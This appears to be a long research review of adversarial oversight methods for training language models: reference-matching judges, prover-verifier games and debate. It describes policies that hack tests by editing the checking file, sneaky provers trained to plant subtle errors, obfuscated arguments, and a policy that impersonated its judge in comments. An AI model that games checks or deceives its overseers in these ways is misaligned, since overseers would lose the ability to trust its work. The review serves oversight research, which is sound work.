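Retraining the critic added 2.7 and 2.3 points on two tests of 30 problems each. That is less than one extra problem per test, although Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 runs. They warn that joint training can lead to reward hacking, because the critic may become too lenient while the reasoner learns to write plausible but uninformative steps. The extra reward for agreeing with correct answers should discourage this. Accuracy on final answers can't show whether it does, because the reasoner can reach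 the right answer even when some of its reasoning is for show.

### Why an ideal judge rewards matching the reference

Two methods from 2026 rely more heavily on reference answers. Both train a judge to estimate whether an answer came from the reference set or the policy, and reward the policy for answers the judge attributes to the reference set. The judge's training is adversarial because it is continually updated to identify the policy's current answers. But it is trained to detect an answer's source rather than misconduct, and its purpose is to improve the policy's answers.

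The idea comes from *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, in which a generator learns to make data that a discriminator can't tell from real examples. The mathematics is short. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the reference distribution and $q(y)$ its probability under the policy. The judge sees equal numbers of answers from each and gives $y$ a probability $D(y)$ of being a reference answer. Its training maximises

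$$\sum_y \big[\,p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y))\,\big].$$

An ideal judge can choose $D(y)$ separately for each answer. Setting the derivative of one term to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

If an answer is three times as common among the references as among the policy's outputs, the ideal judge gives it a score of 0.75. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this score as a local comparison of densities. The score doesn't measure quality in any other way.

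Now let the policy earn $D^*(y)$ for each answer. Its average reward is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,D^*(y) = \sum_y \frac{p(y)\,q(y)}{p(y)+q(y)} = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_y \frac{(p(y)-q(y))^2}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal everywhere. So the policy earns the most, 0.5 on average, when its answers have the same distribution as the references. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves the same conclusion for the original GAN objective, which uses a different measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At the optimum, the ideal judge gives every answer 0.5 and can do no better than guess.

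The result depends on the judge adapting fully whenever the policy changes. Against a fixed judge, the policy would get the most reward by repeating whichever answer scored highest. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, when they trained a policy to write abstracts of research papers and used a fixed Claude Haiku model to compare each one with a real abstract. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a retrained judge, the policy learned to write about biomedicine, the field of the reference abstracts, and its topics remained varied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the retrained judge was also a different model and had learned directly from the reference abstracts.

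### Matching references that contain reward hacking

If the references are honest, matching them means being honest. If they aren't, the ideal judge will teach the policy their faults. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, ran an experiment that makes this concrete. Their policy worked on Countdown-Code, a task that involves combining numbers to reach a target. The policy could also edit the file that tested its solution, so it could pass without solving the problem. They multiplied the reward for passing by the judge's score:

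$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the test}] \times D.$$

Without a judge, the policy hacked the test in more than 96% of its outputs, regardless of the KL penalty's strength. With a retrained judge, hacking rose briefly around the 30th training step, then fell to 1% by the end of training. Accuracy on the real problem rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the judge learned to recognise them as the policy's outputs.

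The formula for the ideal judge supports the first part of this account. The researchers deliberately included reward hacks in 10% of the reference solutions. Suppose the judge can tell only whether a solution is a hack, and the policy hacks 90% of the time. A hack then scores $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.10$ and an honest solution scores 0.90, which pushes the policy strongly toward honesty.

But if the policy hacks only 1% of the time, a hack scores $0.1/(0.1+0.01) = 0.91$ and an honest solution only 0.48. The ideal judge would therefore push the policy back toward hacking in 10% of its outputs, like the references. The test would push the rate higher still, since hacks always pass and honest attempts sometimes fail. The real policy hacked less than this theory predicts, perhaps because the judge could tell its hacks from those in the references, which a different model had written. The 1% result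 thus depended on something other than successful imitation, and it may not recur with other data.

Every hack also left evidence the judge could see, because the judge read both the solution and the edited test file. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a retrained overseer can suppress open misconduct, but it shows little about what happens when the policy can conceal its hacks.

### Where real judges fall short

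A real judge is a network of limited size, and it may rely on whichever difference between the policy's outputs and the references is easiest to detect. When Damani and colleagues gave their judge complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter. Replacing the stories with summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable. But even an ideal judge that reads summaries can only make the policy match the references in what the summaries contain. In both of the 2026 methods, the judge never reads the chain of thought.

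Larger judges came closer to the ideal. On three tasks with known answers, Bou and colleagues used the judge's score as the main reward, without checking correctness. They compared this with rewarding correct answers directly and with training the policy to imitate the references.

| Task | Correct answers rewarded | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
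| Countdown-Code | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

On all three tasks, training with the larger judge worked at least as well as training with the exact check, although Bou and colleagues ran the training with the judge for longer. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training with a judge but no correctness check did not improve accuracy at fixing bugs. Their judge was only as large as the policy. A bug fix can also resemble a human one without working, whereas a product of two numbers resembles the reference answer only if it is correct.

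The judge also has to keep up with the policy. Bou and colleagues deliberately depart from theory by skipping some of its updates when it becomes too accurate, because a judge that rejects everything gives the policy no useful signal. Even then, GANs are prone to producing a narrow range of outputs (*Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2017).

In their hardest experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone. The judge's accuracy repeatedly fell as the policy found a new way to fool it, then recovered. They also trained the judge on some of the policy's older abstracts, and its accuracy on those stayed high. This pattern in the judge's accuracy suggests that the policy was finding new weaknesses more than returning to old ones.

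The policy also became better at fooling evaluators that had no part in training. Each evaluator saw one real and one generated abstract and had to pick out the generated one. Five language models chose wrongly at most 4% of the time before the policy's training and about 35% afterwards. The error rate for human scientists rose from 44% to 55%, and the later figure has a margin of error of about 9 points.

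This rise is partly the intended result, because the policy was supposed to write abstracts that resemble real ones. It would be strong evidence of general evasion if the judge's task had been to detect lies. But the policy had only a title to work from, so the preliminary findings that later abstracts cited to justify their hypotheses were invented. The judge was given only the title and abstract, so it could reward findings for sounding plausible but could not check whether they were real.

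### Task quality and evasion

When a judge compares a policy's answers with references, a fall to 50% accuracy can mean that the policy has learned the task. In the multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy approached 50% as the policy became almost always right. But when a monitor looks for misconduct, the same fall could mean that the policy has learned to evade the monitor. Telling which has happened requires ground truth about the misconduct.

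None of these experiments tracked a held-out overseer's detection rate for a known kind of misconduct as the training overseer changed. Most measured other outcomes: Wolf and colleagues tracked a gold score for general quality, Bukharin and colleagues measured how long training stayed useful, and Liu and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy. Any of these measures could improve while a small amount of misconduct became harder to detect.

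Damani and colleagues came closest, because they could identify every hack exactly. Their final hacking rate was 1%, or about eight of the 800 test problems. They did not report whether a new judge would have found those eight harder to spot than the hacks from around step 30, and eight would be too few to tell.

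## Training a solver and a checker against each other

In the GAN-like methods, the judge learned to tell the policy's answers from reference answers. In *prover-verifier games* like the one Kirchner and colleagues used, the overseer instead learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. A sneaky prover supplies wrong answers that it has learned to make convincing.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a weak but trusted verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover it can't trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a way of training neural networks. In one of its tasks, the verifier had to decide whether a small plus sign in an image was blue, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover told it where to look and earned reward whenever the verifier answered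 "blue", whether or not that was correct.

After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. A second verifier, trained with a prover whose objective was always the right answer, rejected none, because its training had never penalised it for accepting the prover's claims without checking them. The task is tiny, but the experiment directly compares an adversarially adapting overseer with a cooperative one.

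### Completeness, soundness and the order of play

Kirchner and colleagues define what a successful game should produce. Let $h(x)$ be the helpful prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score for solution $z$, between 0 and 1.

- *Completeness* means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution, so $v(x,h(x)) = 1$.
- *Soundness* means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

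Soundness is much harder to establish, because it covers provers that nobody has trained.

The verifier loses reward for misjudging solutions, and half of the solutions come from each role. The prover's reward $r(v,q)$ depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the role. If a helpful prover is right or a sneaky prover is wrong, $q$ is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The theory requires that

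$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \quad \text{for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \quad \text{whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing ones get higher rewards.

The equilibrium in the theorem mentioned earlier is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will make the best possible reply. Here the verifier moves first, and equilibrium is equivalent to completeness plus soundness. The core of the proof is that a verifier would lose reward if it were willing to accept any wrong solution, because the sneaky prover's best reply is to submit that solution. A verifier that judges everything correctly loses nothing, so a verifier that anticipates the prover's reply chooses to judge correctly.

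The outcome depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues showed that if the prover commits to a strategy first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If both commit at once, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover language models

In the theorem, the prover can be any rule that assigns one solution to each problem, so the best reply is always available. A language model samples its solutions at random and can represent only some of those rules. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge both differences.

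The proof also assumes a verifier that judges everything correctly, which a small network may not be able to do. The verifier in the theorem anticipates the prover's next move, whereas the one in the experiment learns from earlier provers' solutions.

Randomness matters here. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied the original game, in which the prover sends a single message. When they relaxed its restrictions on the players' strategies, an equilibrium no longer guaranteed a reliable verifier, nor did a reliable verifier guarantee an equilibrium.

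*Neural Interactive Proofs* restores the link by letting the players exchange several messages and by training on the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error. The worst case matters for oversight because a verifier that is always fooled on one problem in a thousand has a low average error, but a prover can fool it on that problem every time. Minimising the worst case is difficult with a finite set of examples, and the paper's experiments used simpler training. In one, GPT-4o-mini learned, with help from GPT-4o, to judge whether Python programs met their specifications. The best versions of the game improved its accuracy by around 11% over training alone.

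Later theory still assumes a lot about the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) assumes that the verifier has a description of the computation to be done and lacks only the computing power to carry it out. Often nobody can write such a description for the tasks people most want AI to do.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with a verifier that had typically received about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They expanded a set of grade-school maths problems and gave half to each player, so the two never trained on the same problem. One round went like this:

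1. The verifier started again from its original weights. It learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. The prover also started again from its original weights. For each problem, the prompt put it in the helpful or sneaky role at random, and reinforcement learning rewarded it against the verifier, which now stayed fixed. A small KL penalty applied.
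3. In the main runs, the round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then joined the verifier's training data.

Only that data carried over to the next round. The verifier kept encountering old tricks, as the overseer with full memory did in the two-style game.

The reward in the main runs differs from the one in the theory. It depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores below average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. If a solution scores above average, the reward is its margin over the average when it fits the role, and the negative of that margin when it doesn't.

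Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with convincingness scores of 3, 1.5, 0 and −0.5, which average 1. The first earns a reward of 2 if it is correct, and the second loses 0.5 if it is wrong. The third loses 1 even if it is correct, so an unconvincing correct solution gets a lower reward than a fairly convincing wrong one. The theory rules this out, but Kirchner and colleagues found that training worked better when convincingness took priority.

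They also tried a reward closer to the theory, in which every solution that failed to fit its role received the same low score. The sneaky prover's solutions quickly became wrong but only slowly became convincing, and the two roles settled into different styles. A very small classifier could easily tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. Under the main reward, the same kind of classifier could tell the roles apart in the first round but was close to chance in the last.

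### Stronger verifiers, subtler errors

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifiers' growing robustness by how many training steps an attack needed. The sneaky prover shared weights with the helpful one, so to check that this didn't explain the increase, they trained separate attackers that either played only the sneaky role or maximised the verifier's score. These attackers also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds.

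Larger verifiers resisted attacks better. With a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, measured in pretraining compute, no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps. With a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. These results can't establish soundness, because a longer or different attack might still work.

The sneaky prover's errors changed as the verifiers improved. In a solution from early in round 1, it rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In one from round 3, it calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with gallons that cover 400 each. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it budgeted for four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that error. Progress was uneven, since in another round 3 solution it treated November as having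 11 days.

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the wrong solutions. The lowest rating for each solution stayed very low, but the average rating rose, which suggests that the errors shrank to a single step in otherwise sound work.

The evidence that people caught fewer of these errors in later rounds is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, with one minute per solution. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because of learning and fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because it should have made the later solutions easier to judge.

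The evidence on helpful solutions is better. In the main study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and the solutions shown in random order. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when those solutions came from later in its training. By the end of training, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

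For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

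### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The game worked about equally well with verifiers between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When one prover was asked for the age of a girl's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful concepts and then answered 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check even grade-school maths, so it can score nonsense as highly as a proof.

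Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the provers solved many problems but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause of either failure.

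If their explanation is right, using a bigger overseer helps only up to a point. Wong and colleagues' more capable judges did hold up better, but they came from outside the training loop and were far larger than the policy. Developers who check a policy with a copy of itself would recreate the conditions in which this game broke down.

### Deception on request

The sneaky prover's subtler errors show that retraining a verifier can make requested deception harder to spot. They give only limited support to the pessimistic prediction about moving overseers, because the prompt told this prover to introduce a flaw and it lost reward for convincing correct solutions. No amount of detection could have made honesty the better option under these payoffs. The experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary policy would begin to deceive under the same pressure.

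The experiment also doesn't show a skill building up from round to round, because the prover restarted each time. The errors became subtler because crude ones no longer scored well, so each new prover had to search further for errors that did. Human judges had no influence on the training, but if the pilot study is right, their results moved in the same direction as the verifier's. Errors selected to get past one small model may therefore also have become better at getting past people.

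Language models can deceive on request even without such training. In a test described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller, fixed verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, but with 198 runs in each condition, this difference could easily be chance. The test did not measure how well a model would do after training against Haiku's verdicts.

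### Rewarding convincingness alone

A second version of the maths experiment is closer to ordinary training. Kirchner and colleagues removed the two roles, so the prover was never told to deceive, and rewarded it only for the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. Each round ran until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, if it ever did. The researchers then retrained the verifier on labelled right and wrong solutions from throughout the round.

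Accuracy collapsed in many rounds, so a policy can evidently learn to produce convincing wrong answers without being told to. The same overoptimisation occurs with fixed reward models, and the verifier was fixed within each round.

Retraining mostly helped. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some verifiers it eventually went 8,000 steps without collapsing. Verifiers about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most. Smaller verifiers and one as large as the prover benefited less, and a verifier 1/1,000 of the prover's size sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

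These verifiers were less reliable against attackers trained to be wrong on purpose. Their resistance improved in some cases but not others. A verifier trained only on the mistakes of provers optimized for a high score may have gaps that a deliberately deceptive prover can find, which is a reason to include the sneaky role.

It is unclear from the human results whether the errors became subtler. People's accuracy did not change significantly over the first three rounds, but the data come from the same flawed pilot study. Only the version with requested deception gave some sign that people were finding errors harder to catch. This is consistent with the instruction to deceive having mattered, but ten contractors are too few to establish that.

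Both versions also needed correct labels for every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

### Two roles in one set of weights

The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect the shared weights caused this. More worryingly, training the model to write convincing errors as the sneaky prover could lead it to write them as the helpful prover too.

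Research on *inoculation prompting* gives some reason to expect the roles to stay separate. The method adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to the training data, so that the model is less likely to show that behaviour when the instruction is absent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Only the Spanish answers were paired with an instruction to speak Spanish. After training, the model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent. The sneaky prompt has a similar structure, since it adds an explicit request for a flaw to an otherwise ordinary prompt.

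However, the separation can be incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that behaviour that seemed to have disappeared could return when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revived such behaviour most strongly also produced internal activity closer to what the original instruction produced.

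Mixing good and bad examples without any instruction had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat answers mixed with insecure code. In standard tests, it gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time.

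All of these experiments trained models to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning may have different effects. Dubiński and colleagues also found less of the problem when the model had written the training examples itself. But their results suggest that a prover could look honest in its helpful role and still deceive when a prompt resembles those used for its sneaky role.

In the main human study, people judged the helpful prover's right and wrong solutions more accurately over time. This indirect evidence gives no sign that the prover's mistakes became much more deceptive. Average accuracy could still have hidden a small increase in deceptiveness, because it also rises when people recognise more of the correct solutions.

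### The cost of legibility

Training the prover to be easy to check made it less accurate than training it only on correctness, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original results at about 60% accuracy for the prover trained in the game and 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

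A similar tension appears among models that were never trained in such a game. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models the first part of a reasoning model's chain of thought and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The pattern has exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and wrote the most useful reasoning, although at great length.

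In the original game, the same text served as both the prover's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two, partly because pressure on the chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee followed this suggestion by training a solver only to get the right answer and then freezing it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a verifier could check it.

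The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role it must keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role it must argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for this game, with faithfulness to the solver in place of correctness. They tested the game on grade-school maths with Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

| System | Accuracy on test problems |
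|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This is less impressive because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the original game is also uncertain, because the reproduction lost far more accuracy than the original experiment did and differed in its models, training algorithm and several other details. Kim and Lee add that their provers could not reason before writing the proof, which may explain some of the loss.

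The harder test is whether the explanations became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's explanations became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people. In one example, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next. The faithful translator's final version calculates 126 for the second day, then gives the total of 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version follows the same steps but stops at 126.

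Separating the roles also gives the translator an incentive to defend wrong answers convincingly. A faithful translator has to defend whatever answer the solver gives, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical game, the translator earns more when its defence of a wrong answer is convincing. Kim and Lee changed the practical reward so that defending a wrong answer never earns points, but the incentive remained. The translator wrote four explanations at a time. If the answer was wrong, an explanation that scored below average lost 2 points, while one that scored above average lost at most about 1.7. Training therefore still favoured the more convincing defences, and the verifier had to reject them.

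## Debate, where the critic is a rival model

Prover-verifier games need a correct label for every training problem, so developers can't use them directly on questions that nobody can answer. Debate replaces the labels with a second model that earns reward by beating the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

1. Two models receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
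2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, developers can take the answer from the first step and skip the debate.

Each debater's opponent acts as its adaptive adversarial overseer, while the judge usually stays fixed. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge during the game would be a poor test of debate, because it would require knowing the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. But both debaters can keep exploiting a fixed judge's weaknesses, just as a model can keep exploiting those of a fixed reward model.

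### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The method rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as something to test in each setting. The reasoning behind it needs five premises:

- A false answer depends on at least one false step.
- The opponent can find that step.
- The debaters can narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check.
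- The judge then sides with the truth, and doesn't fall for false objections to sound steps.
- Training finds the winning strategies.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater gives a false total for the primes below a million, along with a count for each half of the range. If the counts add up to the total, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits it and gives a count for each part, and after about 20 splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number.

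If all five premises hold, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In terms of the payoffs described earlier, concealing misconduct no longer benefits a model, because a rival of equal ability earns reward for exposing it. Irving and colleagues also prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

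Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using images of handwritten digits. A small classifier, trained in advance and then kept fixed, named the right digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to it. The honest player beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, that figure fell to 74.4%. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the blank space that rules out an 8.

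They also worried about human judges. Someone who already believes a falsehood may reject a correct refutation of it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent has to know which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) found that opponents often can't tell. In its debates on physics questions, with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*. Unlike obfuscation as defined earlier, they don't require a debater to hide anything it knows, because neither side knows where the error is.

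RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors are extremely hard to find, illustrates the problem. A quick test can prove that it has factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The honest debater can reply that the test is sound, so there must be an error somewhere. But the dishonest debater can likewise reply that there must be an error somewhere in the proof that the test is sound.

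Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind, so they don't expect this particular case to defeat debate. But they found no reliable way to tell the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones. If one step in a thousand is wrong and nobody knows which, a debate that examines a single step has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error, so the flawed argument looks almost identical to a long honest one. They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

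### Making the prover locate the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the critic's job. A prover splits its argument into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it was right about the direction, and loses if it was wrong.

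Suppose a false answer rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can identify which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If a human judges that subclaim immediately, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. To do better, the prover, which made the argument, now has to identify the false subclaim.

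This protection requires that an honest prover can answer every subclaim its argument could raise, and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest $\rho$. For example, $\rho$ is 4 for a claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. It is 10 for a chain of ten essential steps, because a 10% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong. The game rejects true answers that have no stable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer mistake.

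Training may also be difficult because an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1/256, a small advantage for a noisy algorithm to find. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per split, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of its definition of stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error.

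Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play this game with reinforcement learning on questions about long passages. With 1-billion-parameter Llama models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but small models and short runs could explain the failure just as well. Since neither player learned the game, the experiment doesn't test whether the game prevents obfuscated arguments.

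### Training debaters on short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the quotes they chose. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech in which it could respond.

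The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts and then kept fixed. The debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first learned to imitate existing debates and then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and scored the speech by the judge's final confidence in that side, regardless of which answer was right. They then used a variant of DPO to make the higher-scoring speech more likely. They did this twice, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches each time.

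On 433 test questions, the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% during this training. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points.

Arnesen and colleagues compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single model with no opponent argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Similar training made the consultant more convincing, raising its win rate from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. The researchers also tried two ways of pairing consultants that never saw each other's arguments.

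| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

### What the consultancy comparison isolates

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge hear both sides. Judges were as accurate after one round of speeches, where nobody could reply, as after two, so there is little sign that refutation, the mechanism in Irving and colleagues' argument, helped them much. The last 2 points in the table combine two differences, since debaters could answer each other and had trained against an opponent.

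Training with an opponent changed what the models learned. By the end, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before DPO. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that estimate is noisy. Nearly all the quotes in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, judge different versions of each model. For debaters, win rates under GPT-4o and under the training judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

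This is good news about one kind of overfitting, but a debater that persuades many judges isn't necessarily honest. The win rates combine debates where the model defended the right answer and debates where it defended the wrong one, and a general skill at defending falsehoods would also carry over to GPT-4o. The rise in judge accuracy suggests that training helped the true side more, but only when a trained opponent argued back.

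The consultancy comparison doesn't show how the debate-trained model behaves without an opponent, because the consultants were different models with different training. Researchers would have to use that model as a consultant and measure how often new judges accept its wrong answers. The two judges are also related models, so they may share weaknesses. And the training was mild, with a strong KL penalty and only two rounds of DPO.

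### A policy that chooses its own answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy training, stronger models and no assigned sides. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles on competition-style maths problems, writing a solution as the proposer and attacking it as the critic. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed fixed as the judge and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

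Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising during training while its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

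The run without a critic resembles consultancy, except that the model could always try to earn its reward by being right. The model still learned to mislead the judge. Conversely, when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy peaked at a similar level. In both cases, the rewards mattered more than the prompt.

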